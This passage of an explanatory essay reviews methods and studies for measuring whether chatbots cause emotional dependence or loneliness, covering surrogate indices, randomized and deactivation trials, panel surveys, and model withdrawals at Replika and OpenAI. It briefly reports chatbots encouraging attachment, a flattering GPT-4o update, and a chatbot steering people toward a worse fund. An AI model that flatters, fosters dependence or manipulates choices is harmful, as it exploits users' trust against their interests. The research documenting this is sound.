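Developers release new models every few months, so they often can't wait a year to learn whether one causes dependence. The *surrogate index*, a method developed by economists, combines several short-run measures to predict a long-run outcome.

The company first takes a group of earlier users whom it surveyed for a year. It estimates how their emotional dependence after 12 months was related to measurements after four weeks. The result, with every measure in SD, might be

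predicted dependence at 12 months = 0.4 × (dependence at 4 weeks) + 0.2 × (times per day the user opens the chatbot)

The company then runs a four-week A/B test of the new version. If the new version raises four-week dependence by 0.05 SD and daily openings by 0.10 SD, the predicted long-run effect is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.04 SD. A fuller calculation would also include what the company knew about each person before the test.

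The prediction depends on the strong assumption that the new version affects dependence after a year only through the measures in the index. If the new version also causes people to lose touch with friends over several months, and this later makes them dependent, the index will miss that part of the harm. Adding an early measure of time with friends would help only if the decline had already started by week four.

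The relationship must also be the same for users of the new version as it was for earlier users, which is doubtful when a chatbot's personality changes. Someone who opens a businesslike chatbot ten times a day may mostly be working, while someone who opens a warmer one as often may need reassurance. Confounding can also bias the index, because people already prone to dependence may have opened the old chatbot more often.

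The index is therefore most useful for deciding which versions need closer study, and a low score is weak evidence that a version is safe. The company can check the index by keeping a holdout group and, after a year, comparing the predicted effect with the measured difference between the groups. If the two disagree, it can change or abandon the index.

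## Running a trial with recruited volunteers

Outside researchers usually cannot run such tests on a company's users, but they can randomize recruited volunteers. They can give people a chatbot and see how they change, or run a *deactivation study*, in which they pay people who already use a chatbot to stop for a time.

### Giving people a chatbot

In the trial run by MIT and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues gave each participant a ChatGPT account set up for one of nine conditions, which combined three kinds of chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot replied in text, in a neutral voice, or in a more expressive "engaging" voice. Some participants could talk about anything. Others received a daily prompt that was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. All participants had to talk to the chatbot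 for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and could continue for as long as they liked.

Across the whole trial, loneliness fell slightly, and so did contact with other people. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbots caused either change. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both. Taking part in a study can also have an effect. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which loneliness gradually declined among people who talked with a companion chatbot, but also in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring.

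The MIT and OpenAI trial can test whether its nine conditions differed from one another, but the reported result changed between versions of the paper. In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that both voices did better than text after controlling for time spent with the chatbot. For example, users of the engaging voice ended 0.11 points lower than text users on a 1-to-5 scale of emotional dependence. The October 2025 revision, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

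### The trouble with adjusting for time

There is good reason to distrust the earlier result because it adjusts for time spent, which is a *post-treatment variable*, meaning one that is measured after people are assigned to conditions and that the assignment may have changed. In this trial the assignment did change it. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for time means comparing people who spent equally long with different chatbots, which causes the same bias as defining heavy users by what they do during a test.

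In the invented example below, neither the text chatbot nor the voice chatbot affects loneliness, and 400 of the 1,000 people in each group are lonely. Lonely people are more likely to have long conversations. Among people who aren't lonely, few type for long, but many enjoy a long spoken conversation.

| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people who talk for long | 200 of 400 | 320 of 400 |
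| Other people who talk for long | 60 of 600 | 300 of 600 |
| Lonely share of those who talk for long | 200 of 260 (77%) | 320 of 620 (52%) |
| Lonely share of those who talk briefly | 200 of 740 (27%) | 80 of 380 (21%) |
| Lonely share of the whole group | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

Voice makes no difference to anyone, yet it looks better both among people who talk for a long time and among people who talk briefly. Only the bottom row compares the randomly assigned groups.

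Adjusting for time can also hide a real harm. If a voice leads people to talk longer, and longer conversations make them dependent, then that dependence is part of the voice's effect, and adjusting for time removes it from the estimate. To learn whether voice is better or worse than text minute for minute, researchers would have to randomize time as well, for instance by assigning people to 5, 15 or 30 minutes a day.

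Adjusting for a variable measured before assignment doesn't cause these problems. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with daily word games over three weeks. It measured loneliness and the desire for social contact on the first day, before participants knew which task they would get.

### Heavy use and missing participants

Fang and colleagues report a link between heavy use and worse outcomes in both versions of their paper. In the March version, people whose daily use was one standard deviation higher ended 0.10 points higher on emotional dependence and 0.03 points higher on loneliness. They also had less contact with other people. In one heading of that version, the researchers write that daily use "impacts" loneliness, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this is not a randomized result. OpenAI acknowledges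 that these correlations are not causal.

The trial also provides little evidence about very heavy use. Even the participant who used the chatbot most averaged under 28 minutes a day, while some people spend hours with companion chatbots.

The lack of significant differences between conditions is only modestly reassuring. If the 981 participants were evenly divided, each kind of chatbot had 327 users. By the working rule for sample size, a comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 SD, or 0.13 SD if starting and final scores correlate at 0.8, but it would usually miss an effect of 0.05 SD.

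A more serious concern is that only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the final sample. Fang and colleagues excluded people who missed the daily task three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages per session, returned surveys late or did not keep to their assigned form of conversation. These are post-treatment variables, and some of the rules were likely to affect the groups differently. The text group could not use voice, but the voice groups could still type, so the last rule would mainly exclude people from the voice groups. If people who disliked speaking to a chatbot typed instead, excluding them would leave people whom voice suited unusually well. It would have been safer to keep surveying the excluded people and analyse them in their assigned groups.

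### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk and colleagues kept far more of their participants. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the end of the fourth week, and dropout did not differ between conditions. Participants could miss one session a week and earned bonuses for completing weeks.

The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to a model's internal calculations. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one in which the chatbot sought a relationship with the user and one in which it avoided one. Adding the vector made the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to create five versions of the same model, from coldest to warmest.

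Steering the model gives a more stable treatment than a written instruction, which users can override. In simulated conversations, the researchers had users ask the chatbot to change its style, for instance to talk like a close friend. Ratings of models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for the steered model. In a trial without steering, participants who wanted a warmer or colder chatbot could ask for one, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

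Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, a measure that Kirk and colleagues call *separation distress*. On a scale from 0 to 100, it was 6.04 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. It peaked at the moderate setting of 0.5, so a trial that compared only the two extremes would have missed the version with the largest effect. When the researchers placed 100 commercial and open models on the same scale as these settings, the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, closer to that peak than to the neutral setting of 0.

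The increase in distress did not come with a measurable change in health. Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions differed by 0.00 SD in emotional health, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This is much more informative than most null results because the trial was large and few people dropped out. Still, the interval includes a harm of almost 0.05 SD, which could matter across a large service. The comparison also can't detect any harm or benefit that both versions share.

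### Saying goodbye

Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment through participants' behavior. When participants had finished everything else, they were told that the servers would be shut down and could choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and ending the study immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time and earned them no extra money.

In all, 44% said goodbye. They had reported much more separation distress than the others (66 points compared with 36), so the choice probably reflects attachment. But people may also say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. In the separate trial with only one conversation, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, equivalent to roughly 28% of people. Few of them can have become attached in one session, so politeness may explain a good part of the 44%.

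The choice of whether to say goodbye also gives only weak support to the finding about separation distress. Participants said goodbye most often to moderately warm versions of the chatbot, but many also said goodbye to the coldest version, and overall the rate did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. Almost 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

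### Testing the one-in-23 figure

In this trial, about 25% of people who talked with relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot showed signs of dependency, meaning they came to want it more while liking it less, compared with about 21% of people who talked with relationship-avoiding versions. The gap before rounding is about 4.3 percentage points, or about one additional person with signs of dependency for every 23 who talked with a relationship-seeking version (1 / 0.043 ≈ 23).

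Each group had about 800 people, so the standard error of the gap is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 800 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 800) ≈ 0.021

and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0 to 8 percentage points. The true figure could be one person in 12, or hardly anyone.

Kirk and colleagues used a one-sided test for an increase and obtained a p-value of 0.025. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.05, right at the threshold. Emotional conversations also produced the pattern more often than political ones (one-sided p = 0.015). Combining the two factors gave the strongest result. For every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking version, instead of political ones with a relationship-avoiding version, one additional person showed the pattern (one-sided p = 0.002). If the three p-values are doubled to make them two-sided, only this last comparison passes Holm's method.

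The pattern's existence is more certain than its meaning. In the main analysis, a person fits the pattern if their liking trends downwards and their separation distress trends upwards, however slightly. Relationship-seeking versions started out more engaging, so liking had further to fall as the novelty wore off. Separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. A participant whose early enthusiasm faded and who felt a little sad at the end would therefore count as showing signs of dependency.

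The trial is fairly good evidence that warmth and emotional conversation together make this pattern more common, but it does not show that one user in 23, or one in 11, becomes emotionally dependent.

### Comparing a chatbot with a person

Researchers can also compare a chatbot with other ways people might spend their time. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues. They recruited 296 first-semester students and randomly assigned them to text a supportive chatbot called Sam, text another first-year student they didn't know, or write one sentence a day in a journal. The journal group shows how loneliness changes over two weeks of daily check-ins without a conversation partner.

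Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking with Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than writing in a journal did, although students reported less negative mood after talking with Sam than after journaling.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* seems to contradict this, but its week-long experiment measured loneliness just before and just after a conversation with a chatbot, and scores fell by an average of 7.6 points. The student trial measured loneliness before the two weeks and on day 15. Julian De Freitas, who worked on the earlier experiment, describes its benefit in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) as short-lived relief that did not accumulate across sessions.

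De Freitas also questions whether the student trial compared Sam fairly with the human partners. The human pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered previous conversations. A chatbot that did not would be a poor stand-in for the companion apps people use. The human partners also offered more than conversation. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group or a campus event, and that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end.

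Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards human partners. Ruo-Ning Li suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it. The researchers did not randomize how much support students gave, so this remains a hypothesis.

The finding that Sam did no better than a journal is also imprecise. With about 99 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more, or 0.35 SD if starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.5. The human group provides less information than its size suggests, because two students who text each other affect each other's answers. UBC rightly cautions that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, and all were surrounded by potential friends, so a chatbot might do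 more for someone like a housebound 80-year-old.

### Taking the chatbot away

Deactivation studies began with social media. When researchers set out to study Facebook's effects, it was hard to find anyone who had never used it, so they studied what happened when users left for a while. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow published one such study in 2020, and Roberto Mosquera and colleagues published another that year. Allcott and Gentzkow later worked on a larger study that also covered Instagram. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to chatbots in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They write that the earlier research suggests time away from social media can increase offline social activity and improve well-being.

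Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319, the control group, to stop for one day. Asking both groups to give something up makes it harder for participants to guess what the researchers expect, and may make people in the control group less likely to feel left out and leave the study.

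A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from a phone. It could not detect the use of other assistants on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report it. Among those who finished the two weeks without AI, 81% complied fully. The effects below are in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Two weeks without AI compared with one day |
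|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the end | −0.16 |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Emotional state | No significant change |
| Time spent working | No significant change |

The fall in loneliness is surprising because few of these people used ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant may replace small exchanges with other people. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues when they could not ask ChatGPT. But only 7.7% of the written comments mentioned turning to people like this, and 42% reported little or no change in social life.

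The researchers also found that people who socialized more after one week were less lonely at the end, and that this could account for part of the effect. That analysis is exploratory, and time spent socializing is another post-treatment variable. Someone who made a new friend in the first week for unrelated reasons would also have socialized more and felt less lonely.

### How firm the loneliness result is

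The estimate of −0.10 SD has a 95% interval of about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be almost twice as large or close to zero. Zhao and colleagues designed the study to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. At the precision they achieved, an estimate had to be at least 0.09 SD in either direction to be significant, so if the true effect is smaller than that, any significant estimate would exaggerate it.

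The p-value of 0.028 also depends on treating loneliness as a separate question. The researchers had preregistered it that way, which is defensible. If they had applied Holm's method to loneliness and emotional state together, the result would have narrowly missed the threshold of 0.025. They had also preregistered an analysis that compared only the first and last surveys, but they instead used those and all the surveys in between. They report that a version of the original analysis gave an effect of similar size and direction.

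Dropout is a further problem. Three of the trials offered very different rewards for staying.

| Trial | Pay | People who finished |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | $100 for the full study | 981 of 2,539 (39%) |
| Kirk and colleagues | £12 an hour plus bonuses | 1,820 of 2,028 (90%) |
| Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI | $22.25 for the surveys plus $80 | 263 of 306 (86%) |
| Zhao and colleagues, one day without AI | $22.25 for the surveys plus $5.71 | 237 of 319 (74%) |

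In the deactivation study, the control group lost more people, probably because they were due less money. If it had kept the same share as the other group, about 37 more of its members would have answered the final survey. By a rough calculation, their absence could explain the whole effect only if they were 0.74 SD less lonely than the controls who stayed, which seems unlikely. But a difference of only 0.08 SD would make the result non-significant. Zhao and colleagues found similar effects when they gave more weight to participants who resembled those who left, although this corrects only for differences they had measured.

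A future study could reduce the problem by offering the control group the same $80 to stop for two weeks at a later date, if they finish the surveys first. Both groups would then have the same reason to stay in the study.

Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and some may have expected to become more sociable. If they were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, they would probably have reported a better emotional state as well, and they did not. This is some evidence against that explanation, but people may expect a break from technology to bring them closer to others without expecting it to make them feel better.

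The follow-up gives more reason for caution about self-reports. Two weeks after the study, people who had stopped using AI for two weeks reported spending 0.43 SD less time on it than the control group. Yet among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. The records cover only one product and come from people who chose to share them, so a real difference is still possible. But if participants overstated how much they had cut back, they might also have overstated how much less lonely they felt. Phone records or daily diaries from people who live with the participants could help settle this.

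The study left out anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week. People who feel they need their chatbot are probably the most likely to refuse, so the people of greatest concern are largely missing. Researchers could offer randomly chosen amounts, such as $40, $100 or $300, to see whether the effects differ among people who take part only for more money.

The study is a good reason to investigate whether everyday use of AI replaces contact with people, but a single result this close to the threshold is not enough to conclude that AI use makes people lonelier.

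### Why the two designs need not agree

The deactivation study and the trials that found no effect on loneliness made different comparisons, so neither refutes the other. Fang and colleagues, and Kirk and colleagues, compared different chatbots with one another, while Zhao and colleagues compared using AI assistants with not using them. Even a trial that gave a chatbot to some people and nothing to others would differ from a deactivation study, because it would measure the effect of starting to use a chatbot rather than the effect of stopping.

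A trial that assigns people to use an AI can recruit newcomers, while a deactivation study needs established users. The trial may ask for five minutes of use a day, while a deactivation study removes whatever people had been doing, which may be an hour of work and an hour of conversation. Stopping also does not simply reverse the effects of starting, since people may have lost touch with friends or forgotten how to do things without help. The table gives three invented examples.

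| How the chatbot affects people | Newcomers after four weeks with it | Established users after two weeks without it |
|---|---|---|
| It takes up evenings they would spend with friends, who are still available | Lonelier | Less lonely |
| It lets friendships lapse over a year or more | Little change | Little change, or lonelier because they have lost their company |
| It comforts them at first, but later they mainly need it to avoid feeling bad | Less lonely | Lonelier |

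In the last example, both trials would make the chatbot look beneficial, although established users might be just as well off without it once they had adjusted. In the second example, both could miss a serious harm.

In the deactivation study, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, a hint that history with the product matters. The effect did not depend on how many minutes a day they had used it. If heavy daily use were itself a major cause of loneliness, we would expect the heaviest users to benefit most from stopping. This comparison is imprecise, and people chose when to open an account, so early adopters may differ in other ways.

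Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning established users to stop using a chatbot for one day, two weeks or eight weeks, and surveying everyone repeatedly for several months. If people feel worse after two weeks but better after eight, the early distress was probably withdrawal. If they feel worse throughout, the chatbot may have been giving them something they could not easily replace.

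## Using panel surveys and product changes when nobody can randomize

Some effects of chatbots may take longer to develop than most trials can last. Researchers can pay people to stop using a chatbot for two weeks, but they can hardly assign someone to confide in one for a year to see whether their friendships lapse. Instead, they can follow people who choose to confide in chatbots, or study what happens when a company or government changes a chatbot for many users at once.

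### Asking the same people repeatedly

In a *panel survey*, researchers question the same people several times, which lets them check whether heavier use comes before or after a rise in loneliness.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports a 12-month panel study with four surveys, four months apart. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), half of the 2,149 participants lived in the UK and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia, and 979 completed all four surveys. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had recently used a chatbot socially, for instance for company or for advice on a life decision.

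The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness.

| Measure | Did lonelier people later use chatbots more? | Were people lonelier after using chatbots more? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about feeling emotionally isolated | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant change |

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is part of a person's stable self-image, which a chatbot is unlikely to change, while feelings of isolation shift more easily. This is plausible, but, as with subgroups, the difference between a significant and a non-significant result could be due to chance. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

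The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is firmer, since it appeared with both measures. It is also evidence that simple comparisons of users with non-users are confounded.

### What a cross-lagged model estimates

Researchers often analyse panels with a *cross-lagged model*, which estimates both directions at once. With surveys every four months, it has two equations:

loneliness now = a × (loneliness four months ago) + b × (chatbot use four months ago) + error

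chatbot use now = c × (chatbot use four months ago) + d × (loneliness four months ago) + error

Among people who were equally lonely four months ago, b measures how much lonelier the heavier users are now. Among people who used chatbots equally then, d measures how much more the lonelier ones use them now.

Lasting differences between people can distort b. Suppose Ana and Ben both score 50 out of 100 for loneliness in March. Ana usually scores 60 and has had a good month, while Ben usually scores 40 and has had a bad one. By July, both are back to their usual scores. If Ana has always used chatbots more than Ben, the model will attribute the 20-point gap in July to her heavier use, even if chatbots have no effect on either of them.

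A different version of the model compares each person with their own average:

loneliness now − own average = a × (loneliness four months ago − own average) + b × (use four months ago − own average) + error

Here b measures whether people are lonelier than usual after using chatbots more than usual. Ana's use in March was normal for her, so it can't explain why she was lonelier in July. This version needs at least three surveys. People whose use never changes provide no information about b, and that includes anyone who has relied heavily on a chatbot throughout the study.

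Neither version can account for an unmeasured factor that changes over time. Suppose Ana's relationship ends in February. She talks to a chatbot more than usual in March, and by July she is lonelier than usual because she has lost touch with the friends she shared with her partner. Both models would attribute her loneliness to the chatbot. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moves and other major events and found that these events did not predict a later rise in chatbot use. That makes this explanation less likely, but a slowly worsening depression could bias both models' estimates in the same way.

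### Six months in Japan and a year on Character.AI

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. At a single point in time, people who used ChatGPT more to ask questions or seek advice tended to be lonelier, and their loneliness was in turn linked to lower well-being. This pattern did not appear in changes over the six months. The researchers suggest that the effects may be short-lived, but there may also have been no effect if lonely people were already more likely to seek advice. Using ChatGPT for programming did predict a decline in well-being over time, but the study examined at least seven uses, so one such result could easily be due to chance.

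*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots heavily at the first survey tended to do so at the second, and heavy users at the second survey had lower well-being. Those heavy users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link between heavy use and lower well-being.

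The estimated effects are small. Someone whose use was 1 SD higher at the second survey spent 0.17 SD less time with people, and each additional SD of time with people was associated with 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a well-being loss of about 0.02 SD through reduced time with people.

The year between surveys also provides less evidence about cause than it seems to. Chatbot use at the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. The important links are between use, time with people and well-being at the second survey, and the researchers measured time with people only then. They adjusted for earlier use and well-being, but the results fit equally well whether people lost friends during the year and then turned to Character.AI, or their chatbot use reduced their time with friends.

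Dropout is another reason for doubt. Almost 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the recruitment platform by the second survey, and heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but they acknowledge that the correction can't remove bias from differences they did not measure.

### Estimating the effect of a product change

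A natural experiment avoids part of this problem because users did not choose the change. Suppose that a company withdraws a warm chatbot model in one country at the end of July and keeps it in a neighbouring country. Researchers have been surveying users in both countries every month. These are the invented averages for loneliness, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | May | June | July | August | September |
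|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who lose the model | 40 | 41 | 42 | 46 | 48 |
| Users who keep it | 35 | 36 | 37 | 39 | 40 |

An *interrupted time series* uses only the first row. Loneliness was rising by one point a month, so the old trend would have reached 43 in August and 44 in September, but the actual scores were 3 and 4 points higher. Researchers would report an immediate jump of 3 points (a change in *level*) and a rise one point a month faster than before (a change in *slope*). This method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the withdrawal.

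*Difference-in-differences* uses both rows. From July to August, loneliness rose by 4 points among people who lost the model and by 2 points among people who kept it, so the estimated effect is 4 − 2 = 2 points. By September it is 6 − 3 = 3 points. These estimates are a point lower than those from the interrupted time series, which include a one-point rise in loneliness in both countries in August that had another cause, perhaps the holidays.

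Difference-in-differences allows the groups to start at different levels, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the withdrawal (*parallel trends*). The matching rises from May to July support this assumption but don't prove it. If factories closed in only the first country in August, the estimate would be wrong.

The method is weaker when people choose when their "treatment" starts. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Reddit posts of 1,984 Replika users with those of similar people who discussed other chatbots, voice assistants or neither. After the Replika users joined a Replika forum, the share of their posts with signs of loneliness rose by roughly half a percentage point more than in the comparison groups. Signs of suicidal thoughts also rose more.

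But the researchers dated each person's treatment from their first post in a Replika forum, not their first use of the app. Someone may join a forum because their life, or their Replika, has just changed for the worse. Joining also gives people a place to write about loneliness they already felt. The researchers checked for parallel trends before the first post, but this can't rule out a change that coincides with joining.

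### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play worldwide, and companions that had flirted with their users now changed the subject. This was Replika's best-known update, and nobody chose its timing in order to study users. In late March, the company restored the feature for people who had signed up before February.

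*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts in Replika forums from January and February 2023. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the order. It had fallen by 1 point around the same date in 2022, so the difference-in-differences estimate is a rise of 12 points. This estimate assumes that, without the removal, the negative share would have changed in early 2023 much as it had a year before. As a second check, the paper also examined another Replika update in June 2023, after which the negative share fell by 4 points.

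Together these comparisons are good evidence that the removal caused the outcry, though not of how many users were upset. Posts quadrupled, from 93 to 374 a day.

Posts with words suggesting mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. But word counts are a crude measure. In a manual reading of 100 posts related to serious mental health effects, only 34 explicitly mentioned such struggles, though 32 of those 34 linked the struggles to changes in Replika.

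### GPT-4o in August 2025

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests, it restored GPT-4o as an option within days. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) calls the switch a rare natural experiment. But most users lost the old model at the same moment, so there was no obvious comparison group of similar ChatGPT users who kept it.

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used an interrupted time series. The study collected 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit community for people with AI partners and scored how pleasant the words were. Before GPT-5's release, the score was rising by 0.00017 a day. There was only a small immediate change at the release, but afterwards the score fell by 0.00033 a day. If both trends were steady, the score after 100 days would be about 0.05 lower than under the old trend.

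A gradual decline is harder to attribute to one event than a sudden drop. ChatGPT's safety restrictions also changed during these months, and the community discussed them at length. Lee and colleagues' sampling may have contributed too. They collected the highest-rated posts of all time and the newest ones, then added more from the same users. Everyday complaints are therefore more likely to appear among the recent posts, which could produce a downward trend even if the community's mood stayed the same.

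De Freitas later studied both withdrawals together, using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each one. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Both this study and the earlier analysis of the Replika withdrawal found a rise, but it was 25 percentage points here and 11 in the earlier one, so the size evidently depends on which posts researchers include and how they label them.

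### What grief after a withdrawal proves

People who grieve for a chatbot were attached to it, and the attachment can be strong. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things. The users expected to mourn their Replika more than a favourite app, car or brand, but less than a pet.

Distress at separation is also part of the definition of emotional dependence, so it is a reasonable warning sign. But it does not show that using the chatbot did harm, just as a widower's grief does not show that his marriage was bad for him. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. He sees a danger in users becoming vulnerable to the company's decisions. On that view, the distress is a harm caused by the withdrawal, and the months of use before it may have been good or bad for the person.

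Only some of the anger was about attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users objected that OpenAI had given them no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which used a protest slogan.

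How a company withdraws a model also matters. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. If it made their companion cold, users rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100 on average, compared with 39 if they could return to the old version. These are predictions about an imagined event, but they fit with *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which found more closure among people who had ended the relationship themselves.

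To learn whether use had been harmful, researchers would have to follow people for months after the withdrawal and compare them with similar people who kept the chatbot. If those who lost it grieved but then saw more of their friends and became less lonely than those who kept it, using it had probably been harmful. Forum posts from the weeks around an update can't show this, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o too quickly for anyone to find out.

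A withdrawal announced in advance offers a better opportunity because researchers have time to recruit people who are about to lose a model. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would end developers' access to GPT-4o that February. But people may start grieving or switching models as soon as they hear the news, so the best baseline is a survey from before the announcement.

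### Rollouts, outages and bans

Companies often release an update to some users before others. If they choose the first users at random, this *staged rollout* is as good as a randomized trial until the other users get the update. If paying customers go first, researchers need difference-in-differences and have to assume parallel trends, meaning that both groups' outcomes would have changed by the same amount without the update. The rollout must also last long enough for the outcome to change. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 over two days, which is too short to measure an effect on loneliness.

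Outages happen without warning, so users can't prepare for them. Researchers who already send short surveys at random times could compare answers during an outage with answers at the same hour in other weeks. But they can learn little about lasting harm from an outage of a few hours.

National bans last longer. Boles reports that Replika is still banned in Italy, so researchers could in principle have compared Italian users with Spanish ones. But Replika removed erotic role-play everywhere, which upset Spanish users too, so the comparison would have shown only the additional effect of losing the whole app. Some Italians may also have disguised their location to keep using it.

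### What companies would have to publish

Outsiders often don't know when a chatbot changed. Zhang and colleagues could not determine whether Character.AI altered its models or moderation during their study. De Freitas and colleagues, citing a Reddit thread, suspected that Replika had adjusted its filters several times after the first removal. A public, dated change log would solve much of the problem.

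| What the log should contain | What researchers could do with it |
|---|---|
| The date and time of each change to the model, its system prompt, filters or memory | Look for a break at the right moment |
| Which countries and types of account received it, and when | Find a comparison group |
| How the company chose who went first | Tell a random rollout from a selective one |
| Outages, reversals and emergency fixes | Avoid blaming one change for the effect of another |

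Companies should also label every reply in a user's exported chat history with the model version that produced it. Researchers could then match a volunteer's survey answers to the version that person was using.

A company may object that a detailed log of product changes would help competitors or people trying to get around its safety filters. It could publish only the date and general type of each change, and hold back sensitive entries for a few months. Researchers would lose little from the delay, because they can analyse a change long after it happened.

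Researchers can't go back and survey people, so a log is most useful alongside a panel that is already running, with short surveys every week or two and enough users of each major chatbot. The next time a company withdraws a model overnight, the researchers would already know how lonely its users had been the week before.

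## Detecting shifted choices and opinions

A chatbot can change which phone someone buys or what they think about a tax without their noticing, whereas people who grieve for a withdrawn chatbot know that something has happened to them. Those who do notice the influence may be grateful for it. A changed choice is also harder to classify as harmful than distress is, because good advice changes choices too.

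Experimenters can measure whether AI advice leads people to worse choices by designing a choice with a right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which would leave them with more money whatever the market did. This was hard to spot because each fund charged less than the other on one of two fees. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing that fund was 23.6 percentage points higher than among people without advice. When it promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one was 29.3 points lower than among people without advice.

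Few real decisions have such a clear answer. Researchers can still measure a good deal without deciding whether a new choice is better than the old one:

- how many people change their choice, and by how much
- whether the changes mostly go in one direction
- how long they last
- whether they earn money for the provider or an advertiser
- whether people stand by the choice once they know how the chatbot influenced it

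A lasting shift in people's choices is strong evidence of harm if it benefits an advertiser and people want to undo it once they are informed. If they still endorse their choices after learning everything relevant, the chatbot may have given good advice.

### Following personal advice

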